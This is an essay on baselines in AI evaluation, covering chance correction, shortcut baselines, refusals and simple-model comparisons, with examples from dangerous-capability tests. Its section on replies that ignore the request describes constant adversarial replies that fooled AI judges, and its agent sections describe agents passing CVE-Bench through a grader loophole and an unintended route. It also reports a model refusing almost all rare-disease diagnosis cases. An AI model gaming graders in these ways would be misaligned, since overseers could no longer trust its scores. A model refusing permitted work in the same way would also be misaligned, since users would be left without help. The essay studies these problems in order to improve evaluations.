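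When the categories have a fixed meaning, shuffling can't balance them, so the results table should include the majority baseline. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports it in a separate row because 67% of the skin images fall into one class. The evaluator should identify the most common answer from separate data, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* does with its training questions.

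Careful test designers still leave in patterns that give away the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that grade other systems' answers, reports such a flaw in its own construction. Correct and incorrect answers alternated, and the prompt templates rotated in step with them, so the template alone revealed the answer. Every check in place at the time missed this. The paper recommends that before evaluators report models' scores, they report what score is possible without the ability being tested.

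### Rescaling a score for chance

A score of 40% is impressive if the chance level is 2% and unimpressive if it is 33%. The chance-corrected score puts both on one scale, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is a perfect result:

chance-corrected score = (score − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

Corrected for a 25% chance level, Beam's 62.4% on WMDP-Chem becomes (0.624 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.50. Its 52% on the virology questions becomes 0.51 if the chance level is 1.8%. The correction reduces the gap between the two scores from about ten percentage points to about one.

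*STEER-ME* (2025) applies the same correction as a penalty. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1), so blind guessing averages zero. *MuseBench* (2026) corrects each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. This is the better method. In the earlier test, half the questions have two options and half have ten. If a model answers one half correctly and guesses on the other, correcting each question separately gives it an average of 0.5, whichever half it guesses on. If the evaluator corrects only the overall score, the model averages 0.64 when it guesses on the two-option half and 0.36 when it guesses on the ten-option half.

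The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated exams on this assumption in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*. With five options, a student who knows half the answers scores 60% on average. Correcting for guessing changed none of the pass or fail results, as long as the pass mark moved with the scores. So the correction can't change the ranking of models on a single test with a fixed number of options, but it is useful for comparing scores across different tests.

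Knowledge is often partial. A model that can rule out two of four options on every question, and then guesses, scores 50% on average. The formula converts this to 0.33, the same score it gives a model that can answer a third of the questions and guesses on the rest. The formula also rewards habits that happen to match the answer key, since always answering C on RippleBench-WMDP-Bio earns 0.25.

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels, avoids this second problem. It uses the same formula, but the evaluator calculates the chance level by multiplying each letter's share of the answer key by its share of the model's answers and adding up the results. A model that always answers C has a chance level of 0.441 × 1 = 0.441, which is also its score, so kappa is 0. For balanced accuracy, the evaluator instead calculates the share correct separately for questions whose answer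 is A, B, C or D, then averages the four shares.

| Rule on RippleBench-WMDP-Bio | Accuracy | Chance-corrected (25%) | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each letter equally often | 25.0% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Letters in the key's proportions | 35.3% | 0.14 | 0 | 25% |
| Always C | 44.1% | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Always D | 8.1% | −0.23 | 0 | 25% |

Balanced accuracy and kappa both show that all four rules have no skill, but each can mislead when one category is rare. Suppose a cyber test contains 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of them with a security flaw. Always answering "no flaw" gives 90% accuracy, the same as a model that finds 90 of the flaws and correctly clears 810 of the 900 sound pieces. Balanced accuracy is 50% for always answering "no flaw" and 90% for the model, and kappa is 0 and 0.59, respectively.

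Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 pieces are flawed and the model is as good as before. It flags 9 real flaws and 99 pieces of sound code. Balanced accuracy is still 90%, although 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. Kappa falls to 0.14. It would be 0.80 if half the code were flawed, so kappas from tests with different proportions of flawed code are not comparable. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) identifies unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers gets the higher kappa.

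Balanced accuracy is also unstable when a category has few examples. In *How much can music listening habits tell us about mental health?*, 542 people reported that music improved their mental health, 169 reported no effect and 17 said it made things worse. Getting one more of the 17 right raises three-way balanced accuracy by 2 percentage points, while getting one more of the 542 right raises it by 0.06. If a category has no examples, balanced accuracy is undefined.

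### Could the score be luck?

None of these measures takes account of the number of questions. A binomial test does, by calculating how often a guesser would do at least as well. If the chance level is p, the probability of x or more correct answers out of n is the sum of

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

for every i from x to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser averages 25 correct and reaches 33 or more about 4.5% of the time. So 33 is the lowest score that passes the usual 5% limit.

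The significance test is only useful if its chance level is appropriate. If chance is set at 25%, a model that always answers C on RippleBench-WMDP-Bio would appear to beat it by an overwhelmingly significant margin. The benchmark has so many questions that even a score of 25.2% would be statistically significant, though the difference would not matter in practice.

Small tests have the opposite problem. On ten four-option questions, a model needs six correct answers to pass the 5% limit. A model with a true accuracy of 40% on such questions would get at least six correct only about one time in six, so the test would usually fail to detect that it does better than chance.

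The binomial test also assumes that the answers are independent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), models answered each question five times. Two small models scored 22% and 31% on the multiple-choice questions, neither significantly above chance. Five answers to the same question are often nearly the same, so an evaluator who counted them as five separate questions would exaggerate the evidence.

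*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes reducing the effect of lucky guesses by giving credit only for questions that a model gets right every time it is asked. With five options, the probability that a random guesser gets one question right ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 million. But a model that always answers A will get every question whose answer is A right all ten times. The evaluator has to reorder the options between repeats to detect this.

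### When evaluators report the best of many results

A model's score can change a great deal with the wording of the prompt. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reason to try many prompts and report the best result, since a determined attacker would also keep trying. But the best of many random guessers will tend to score higher than a typical one. In 2024, Yauney and Mimno therefore proposed the maximum random baseline, the expected score of the best random guesser when there are as many guessers as prompts.

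Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets x or fewer questions right. The probability that all of t independent guessers get x or fewer is F(x)ᵗ. The best guesser therefore gets exactly x right with probability F(x)ᵗ − F(x − 1)ᵗ, and averaging over all values of x gives the baseline. For 100 four-option questions, the results are:

| Prompts tried | Average best score from luck | Score that luck reaches less than 5% of the time |
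|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 200 | 37% | 42% |

If an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports the best score, a score of 33% would pass the ordinary binomial test, but the best of ten random guessers scores at least that high 37% of the time. The problem is smaller on tests with more questions, because random guessers' scores tend to fall closer to 25%.

Yauney and Mimno ran six small language models on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each, usually with 200 different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The best score was above the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not exceed the maximum random baseline. When they reanalysed published results from stronger models or larger tests, only 3% to 10% changed in this way.

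They also checked whether a good result held up on questions the search had not used. A best score above the ordinary chance level often did not hold up. Scores above the maximum random baseline held up more reliably, but this stricter baseline also rejected some prompts that did work. Its overall accuracy at predicting above-chance results on new questions was slightly lower, at 79% compared with 82% for the ordinary chance level.

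In a dangerous capability evaluation, such a rejection can mean missing a real capability. The formula also assumes that every prompt is an independent guess. If ten wordings lead a model to nearly the same answers, the model has effectively had fewer than ten guesses, and the baseline is too high. The safest procedure is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and run it once on another, where the ordinary chance level applies again. Otherwise, evaluators should at least report the number of prompts they tried. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers from a 2023 conference and found three that reported the best of several results. Only one of the three gave the number of tries.

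The same reasoning applies to AI agents that attempt a task several times. If a single attempt succeeds by luck with probability p, at least one of t independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. A 5% chance becomes 14% with three attempts and 40% with ten. On a four-option question, three independent random guesses include the right answer 58% of the time.

Reflection gave Beam three attempts at each of ten computer-based biology tasks. Beam passed 82.1% of the completed attempts (Pass@1) and solved every task at least once (Pass@3 of 100%). Three independent attempts at an 82% success rate would solve about 99% of tasks, so the Pass@3 score adds almost no information beyond Pass@1. On a second set of ten tasks, which AI graders scored from 0 to 1, Beam averaged 27.9% across all attempts and 51.6% when only the best of three counted, which raised its rank among 13 models from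 eleventh to fifth. Reflection concludes that Beam can produce fairly strong solutions but does so inconsistently. That is plausible, but taking the highest of three scores also favors attempts that were graded generously.

Random guessing rarely solves tasks like these, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A simple script or an older model is a better baseline, as long as it gets the same number of attempts as the model being tested. The relevant score is the best of three attempts if the user can tell a working result from a failed one, and the average otherwise.

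### Refusals that count as wrong answers

Every guessing rule so far requires an answer to every question. Models sometimes decline, especially on hazardous topics, and evaluators often mark a refusal as wrong. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score is (1 − r) × a. On a four-option test, a blind guesser who refuses 40% of the questions scores 15%. A model that would get 60% right if it answered everything scores below 25% once it refuses more than about 58%, assuming it is equally likely to refuse easy and hard questions.

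A score far below chance usually has a cause other than ignorance, such as refusals, always choosing a letter that rarely matches the key, or a fault in the marking. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser gets 16 or fewer right only about 2% of the time. Reflection found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the marking software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before marking.

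*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much refusals can lower a model's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, a test modelled on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% when refusals were marked as wrong, the lowest of four models, but 96.6% on the questions it answered, the highest. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 99.4% of the cases and scored 0.36%, while the other models put the correct diagnosis first in 21% to 28% of cases.

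Researchers disagree about how to score refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks them as wrong, because a model could otherwise raise its score by skipping hard questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks, leaves refused runs out of the pass rate. Marking refusals wrong measures what an ordinary user gets, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring ability, but only if the refused questions resemble the rest. On MedQA, the refused questions did not look especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, most of them because it refused, and 215 of the 258 were questions that all three other models got right.

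*JudgeSense* recommends reporting the range of possible scores as well. Fable 5's score on MedQA would be 79.7% if every answer it refused to give would have been wrong, and about 97% if every one would have been right. On RareBench the range is 0.4% to 99.7%, so the test provides almost no information about the model's ability.

For a rule-out evaluation, the upper end of the range is the safer figure, because a refusal is evidence about a safeguard that someone may find a way around. Reflection reports scores with and without refusals for one of its biology tests, and Beam's score rises only from 37.9% to 39.8%. For the virology test, Reflection marks any refusals as wrong without counting how many there were, so Beam's 52% is a lower limit on what it could score if it answered everything.

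Refusals can also distort a baseline. When *JMed48k* removed the images from questions that needed them, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes replied that the figure was missing and gave no answer. Marking those replies as wrong lowers the no-image score and overstates how much the images matter. *JMed48k* also ran a separate check in which the models had to guess.

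## Scoring well without doing the task

Shuffling the answer options stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the same letter. It doesn't remove clues in the wording of the options, or stop an agent from passing some tasks by doing nothing. Evaluators look for these problems with a shortcut baseline, which is the score of a system that isn't given the information the task is meant to require.

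The null model that answers questions about laboratory images without seeing them is one example. An evaluator can also remove the question, a search tool or an agent's actions, keep everything else the same and score the results as usual. The answers can come from a new classifier trained on the reduced inputs, an existing language model prompted to pick the most likely option, or a fixed rule such as "choose the longest answer". A trained classifier can find clues specific to one test, but training it usually takes thousands of solved examples. A language model needs few or no examples, but its answers also draw on information about the subject from its earlier training, which makes its score harder to interpret.

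Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and 50% when it sees only the options. Its chance-corrected score is 0.73 using the usual 25% chance level, and 0.60 using the 50% shortcut baseline instead. Neither score directly measures knowledge. The shortcut baseline shows how much of the score a system could get without the question, but a model that can see the question may ignore the clues in the options.

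### Labels that one sentence gave away

Researchers demonstrated the problem in 2018 on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Someone who sees only the hypothesis should have to guess.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypothesis alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, a data set built from photo captions, where the majority baseline is 34%. The classifier could do this because the online workers who wrote three hypotheses for each caption tended to use different words for each label. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "sleeping", or mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed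 dogs. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might or might not be true tended to be longer, in part because workers added a reason or a purpose. The worked example in the instructions contained several of these patterns, and workers may have copied them from it.

They then called the test items that the classifier got right "easy" and the others "hard". One of the best systems of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The overall score overstated the system's ability, although the system clearly did more than read clues. The hard score may slightly understate its ability, because the clues on those items point to a wrong answer.

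In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. It beat the majority baseline on six of ten data sets. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%. It did no better than the baseline on the four smallest data sets, which had about 10,000 sentence pairs or fewer. The network may have had too little data to learn from, so a test may still contain clues even when a trained baseline fails to find them.

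Researchers still build such classifiers, now with stronger models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, on hypotheses alone.

### Answering from the options alone

Large language models made the baseline much easier to run, because they don't have to be trained for it. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the options from three well-known tests without the questions, along with 5 to 25 solved examples. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. People wrote its correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have told them apart by style alone.

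The paper then looked for the cause. To test for memorised answers, it kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or omitted them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the majority baseline. When the models judged each option separately, they did worse on two of the three tests than when they saw all four together, so comparing options helps. Finally, the models wrote down the question they thought was missing and answered that, which worked about as well on the same two tests as choosing from the options directly. In a sample of 43 correct answers from one model, the invented question had the same meaning as the real one 42% of the time.

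Newer models can also do this. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 of them on three tests, and all scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on ARC, a test of school science. Step-by-step reasoning raised the options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, and making one model reason for longer helped only slightly. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, three models that answered without reasoning did nearly as well without the questions as with them, so their ordinary scores on that test are weak evidence of graduate-level knowledge. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the models reasoned, so the evaluator should run the baseline and the real test with the same settings.

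Balepur and colleagues also sorted 180 reasoning transcripts by strategy. Some models relied on superficial features, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. A transcript may not show how a model really reached its answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the tests had leaked into training data. Still, the results suggest that some options-only success comes from more than superficial cues.

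### A biology hazard test without its questions

WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Researchers often use it to check whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. A model that always chose the longest option would score 46%.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. They needed a better measure of whether the filtered models were ignorant of the subject, because exam technique could have raised the models' scores.

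Three other models received the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, so leaked answers probably don't explain its score. All three models answered the same 405 questions (31.81%) correctly. If their successes had been unrelated, that number would have been about 179. The excess suggests that some questions are much easier than others to answer from the options alone, and that the same questions tend to be easier for different models.

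O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as WMDP-Bio Robust. They also made a cloze version, in which the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Chance is still 25%. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out 197 that make no sense without a visible list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

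| Model | All questions | Shortcut | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | about chance |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | about chance |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

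The first three rows are the study's own models, and the others are open models of similar size. (The strong filter's results on the two subsets imply an overall score of 39.28%, slightly below the published 39.91%.)

For the unfiltered model, the chance-corrected score falls from 0.37 on all questions to 0.24 on the robust ones and 0.15 on the cloze version. Both filtered models score below the longest-answer rule on the full test, and the unfiltered model beats it by only 7 points. The format also affects rankings. Llama 3.1 leads Tulu-3 by 3 points on the full test and trails it by 3.5 on the cloze version.

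The robust subset still contains some clues. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 answers about 34% of the subset correctly, Llama 4 Scout about 29% and OLMo 2 about 27%. These rates come from subtracting the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from each model's total. They make the subset look more robust than it is, because the selection removed those 405 questions based on these same models' answers. A model not used in the selection would give a fairer check.

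WMDP-Cyber, the companion test on computer attacks, may have a similar weakness, but the evidence is limited. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed cyber knowledge from a model and then tried to bring it back by training the model on other facts. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose (52%) and in 1 of the remaining 7 (14%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang found the pattern by asking a language model to search these same questions for one, so it still needs testing on others.

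In one of Sondej and Yang's examples, a question asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and only the right answer mentions a maximum length. A person with no cyber knowledge could pick it by matching the words, but only if they had read the question. An options-only baseline leaves out the question and would miss this clue, so a low score on that baseline doesn't show that a test is free of shortcuts.

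### Does answering from the options take real knowledge?

The main objection to the robust subset is that it may remove good questions. One of the example shortcut questions in O'Brien and colleagues' paper asks what a viral enzyme does, and only one option describes something that this kind of enzyme does. A virologist could use their knowledge of virology to pick it without seeing the question. If many of the 405 are like this, removing them makes a knowledgeable model look more ignorant than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a rule-out evaluation.

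A partial test with the filtered models shows that the shortcut questions measure some of the relevant knowledge, at least when the model can see the whole question. Removing text about biological threats from the training data lowered the score on these questions by 17 points with the weak filter and 24 with the strong one. The score should barely have changed if exam technique were enough to answer them. The robust questions showed a smaller drop of 8 to 9 points, partly because their scores had less far to fall. The strong filter removed about half of the score above chance on both sets, while the weak filter removed a third on the shortcut questions and half on the robust ones.

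Even the filtered models got 49% to 57% of the shortcut questions right, but only 34% to 35% of the robust ones. Clues in the wording or general biology that the filters left in could explain the higher shortcut scores. Practice at multiple-choice tests doesn't seem to explain the difference between filtered and unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

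A more direct test would give the filtered and unfiltered models only the answer options, without the questions. If both did equally well, they would have to be using clues in the wording or general knowledge. If the filtered models dropped towards 25%, answering from the options would depend on the knowledge the test is supposed to detect.

The full multiple-choice test can exaggerate the danger, because someone planning an attack has to produce the right answer, which is harder than recognising it among four options. O'Brien and colleagues found a sign of this when they tried to draw out hidden knowledge by altering the models' internal activity. The technique worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version. They suspect that it had taught the models a general way of answering multiple-choice questions.

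The objection is strong enough that the robust score shouldn't replace the full one. A developer trying to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge should report both, and treat a high score on the shortcut questions as unexplained until someone has run the options-only test on that model.

### Agents that do nothing

Evaluators usually grade an AI agent on the state of the environment when it finishes a task. Removing the agent's actions is therefore equivalent to removing the question, and an agent that stops immediately should fail every task.

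An agent can pass some tasks on τ-bench, a test of customer service, by doing nothing. These tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and decline, but the marking software checks only that the booking database is unchanged and, in some tasks, that the reply contains certain text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model of 2024, passed 35% of the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which prints out the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks only require the reply to contain a particular piece of text.

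Repeating the test doesn't reveal this flaw, since the idle agent passes the same tasks every time. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4o was useless. GPT-4o could have solved anywhere from none to more than half of the 62% of tasks that an idle agent fails, depending on how many of its successes came from the other 38%. Reporting the two groups separately would show how many it solved, just as balanced accuracy reveals when a model always answers "no flaw".

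The same problem has affected CVE-Bench, which tests a dangerous skill, the ability of agents to exploit real weaknesses in websites. Two flaws made the test easier to pass, which would cause false alarms. For one type of attack, the marking software searched a log for a certain command without checking that it had run. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere in a request, which according to Zhu and colleagues inflated measured performance by 32.5%. For another type, agents could reach the target server by a route that the designers had left open by mistake. The researchers noticed because the agents passed that check so consistently, and closing the route lowered success rates by 10%.

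Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the results of trivial agents next to those of real ones. Their example report for BIRD, a test of writing database queries, lists scores of 0% for an agent that does nothing and 92.96% for a human expert.

### Replies that ignore the request

A program can also pass a test by returning an answer that doesn't depend on the input. Zhu and colleagues describe a test of code for graphics chips in which one task is to subtract 2 from each input and replace negative results with 0. The random test inputs never exceed 2, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

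Written answers are harder to grade, and many evaluators use a language model to grade them. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested such AI judges with "null models", programs that return the same text for every request. A human grader would never prefer such a reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 judges each reply against one from a reference model. Constant replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high score won less than 1% of the time.

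A constant reply designed to confuse the judge did far better, although its designers had not used the test's requests to build it:

| Test | Constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

These figures describe judges from 2023 and 2024, and current judges may give the same reply a lower score. The figures also show that an evaluator needs more than one kind of constant reply. An ordinary one shows whether the judge gives high scores to irrelevant answers, which this judge did not. The evaluator also needs an adversarial one, to check whether a system trained or prompted to score well with the judge could do so without doing the task.

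Careless grading is still a realistic concern. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, one task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the AI judge accepted an agent's answer of two times that add up to 53 minutes. Zhu and colleagues also found that the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

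For a dangerous capability evaluation, the most useful constant reply may be a fluent but generic one, such as a plan that has all the expected headings but no usable detail. AI graders gave Beam partial marks on one set of biology tasks. Those marks could reflect real progress, or they could be marks that any tidy report would earn. Grading a generic report on the same scale would help show which.

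### What each repair costs

Removing the shortcut questions is the easiest fix, but going from 1,273 questions to 868 widens the margin of error by about a fifth and makes new results hard to compare with old ones. The subset also depends on the models used to select it, so a stronger model may be able to answer more of the remaining questions from the options alone. Removal can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if an evaluator deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

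Rewriting a question keeps it in the test but takes someone's time. Balepur and colleagues describe a question whose options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose wrongly. On a hazard test, an expert has to do the rewriting, since the new option must be plausible and the answer key must remain right. Test writers can avoid some of this work by controlling for obvious clues from the start. When O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new biology questions, they told it to keep the answers similar in length and to try not to make the correct one the longest.

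Removing the answer options also removes the clues that come from comparing them, but it makes real knowledge harder to detect. On the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance, compared with 28 on the full test, which leaves much less room to measure a safeguard's effect. A model may also assign a low probability to the official wording of an answer it would have given correctly in other words. If the model writes its own answer, a lucky guess becomes very unlikely, but the answer then needs grading. An AI judge has the problems described in the previous section, and human experts are slow and expensive.

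Stricter checks can reject good work. An evaluator who lists the acceptable end states may leave one out, and a capable agent that reaches it will fail. Detailed checks also break when the environment changes. In OSWorld's web browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the live websites had changed since the test's release. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. An error of that size on a cyberattack test could lead evaluators to miss a dangerous agent.

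An evaluator can look for both kinds of error by running two scripted agents before any real one. One does nothing and should score 0%. The other, which Zhu and colleagues call an oracle solver, carries out a known solution to every task and should score 100%. If the oracle fails a task, the task or its scoring is broken, and a real agent's failure on that task is no evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

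## Simple methods and existing tools

A baseline that does the task properly by simpler or older means, such as a linear regression, a short script or an ordinary security scanner, is harder to beat than an agent that does nothing. Unlike a system that skips the task, it gets all the information the task requires. Suppose an AI agent finds 12 of 20 security flaws. If a free scanner finds 11 of the same 12, the agent gives an attacker little that is new, at least on these targets. The same score is much more worrying if the scanner finds none.

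### Tuning the old method as carefully as the new one

Researchers who propose a new method often try many settings for it but run the older method once, with its defaults. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the choice of settings moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 50 settings will then average about 4.5 points above a typical one, so the new method will appear to win by that much, although the old one would have gained just as much from the same search. Researchers should search settings for both methods, using data separate from the final test.

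Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had this problem for years. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those seven. In a larger 2021 follow-up, simple methods beat 11 of 12 neural methods.

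*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2022) showed that a one-layer linear model beat several elaborate transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on nine data sets. A few months later, Nie and colleagues published PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments and generally beat the linear model. The simple baseline had exposed a weakness in particular transformer designs, which better designs overcame.

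### Predicting the effects of switching genes on and off

The best-documented recent case comes from cell biology. In a perturbation experiment, researchers switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained large "foundation models" on data from millions of cells, and some are meant to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

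*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods. One data set recorded the effects of activating 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single activations and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The test used five random splits and measured the error on the 1,000 most active genes.

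One baseline, called "no change", predicts that the cell looks the same as an untreated one. Another, the additive baseline, adds up the two separate effects:

predicted activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 with A and 5.5 with B, the prediction for both together is 6.5. This baseline uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

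The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect different from the sum of their separate effects, so a more complex model ought to be useful here. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of 124,000 possible ones, and no deep model found them better than the "no change" baseline did. That baseline can find some because it predicts 5.0 in the example, well below the additive 6.5, which amounts to predicting that the two effects partly cancel. Most real interactions were of this kind. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted the same activity regardless of which genes the researchers had activated.

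The models also had to predict the effects of switching off single genes that were absent from the training data. The main baseline here was a linear model:

predicted activity = G × W × Pᵀ + b

G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P describes each perturbed gene with ten numbers, W is a 10 × 10 table that the model learns, and b is each gene's average activity across the training perturbations. An even simpler baseline always predicts b. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. A linear model consistently beat everything else when its P came from perturbation experiments on another cell line, so relevant data helped more than a complicated design.

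Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair to the deep models. They asked the original developers to review their code, and when one team sent a correction that made its model worse, they kept the better version. But they mostly used default settings and stopped fine-tuning after three days, so a longer search might have improved the deep models' results. They didn't search extensively for the best linear model settings either, and used ten dimensions and the same small penalty on large weights for all of them.

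Earlier papers had made the deep models look better partly by comparing them with weak baselines. The linear model in the original tests of scGPT, one of the foundation models, appears to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen. Another baseline, CPA, was not designed for unseen genes. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) had already found a simple method that beat the leading deep models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

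### Disputes about metrics and data

Critics replied that the usual metrics favour models that predict the average response. A common metric, Pearson delta, correlates predicted and observed changes relative to untreated cells. Suppose an experiment measures 100 genes. Every perturbation stresses the cells, which raises the same 20 genes by one unit, and also raises five other genes, specific to that perturbation, by the same amount. A model that predicts only the shared 20 gets a correlation of 0.87, although it predicts none of the specific effects. *Systema* proposes comparing each prediction with the average perturbed cell, which removes the shared response. Without that correction, simple averages did about as well as established models in the paper's tests on ten data sets.

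Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, traced the strong results of the average to the same problem and proposed giving more weight to genes whose activity really changes. A related paper, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested 13 metrics on 14 data sets to see whether each clearly separates an uninformative prediction from a nearly perfect one based on repeated measurements. On the metrics that pass, deep models beat the average, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one. This check is more convincing than picking a favourable metric afterwards because it doesn't depend on which model wins.

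The new metrics also have drawbacks. In their slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025), Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze note that a test restricted to the genes that changed most has no negative examples. Such a test therefore doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stay the same. They add that it is unclear what a good baseline would be when the reference is the average perturbed cell.

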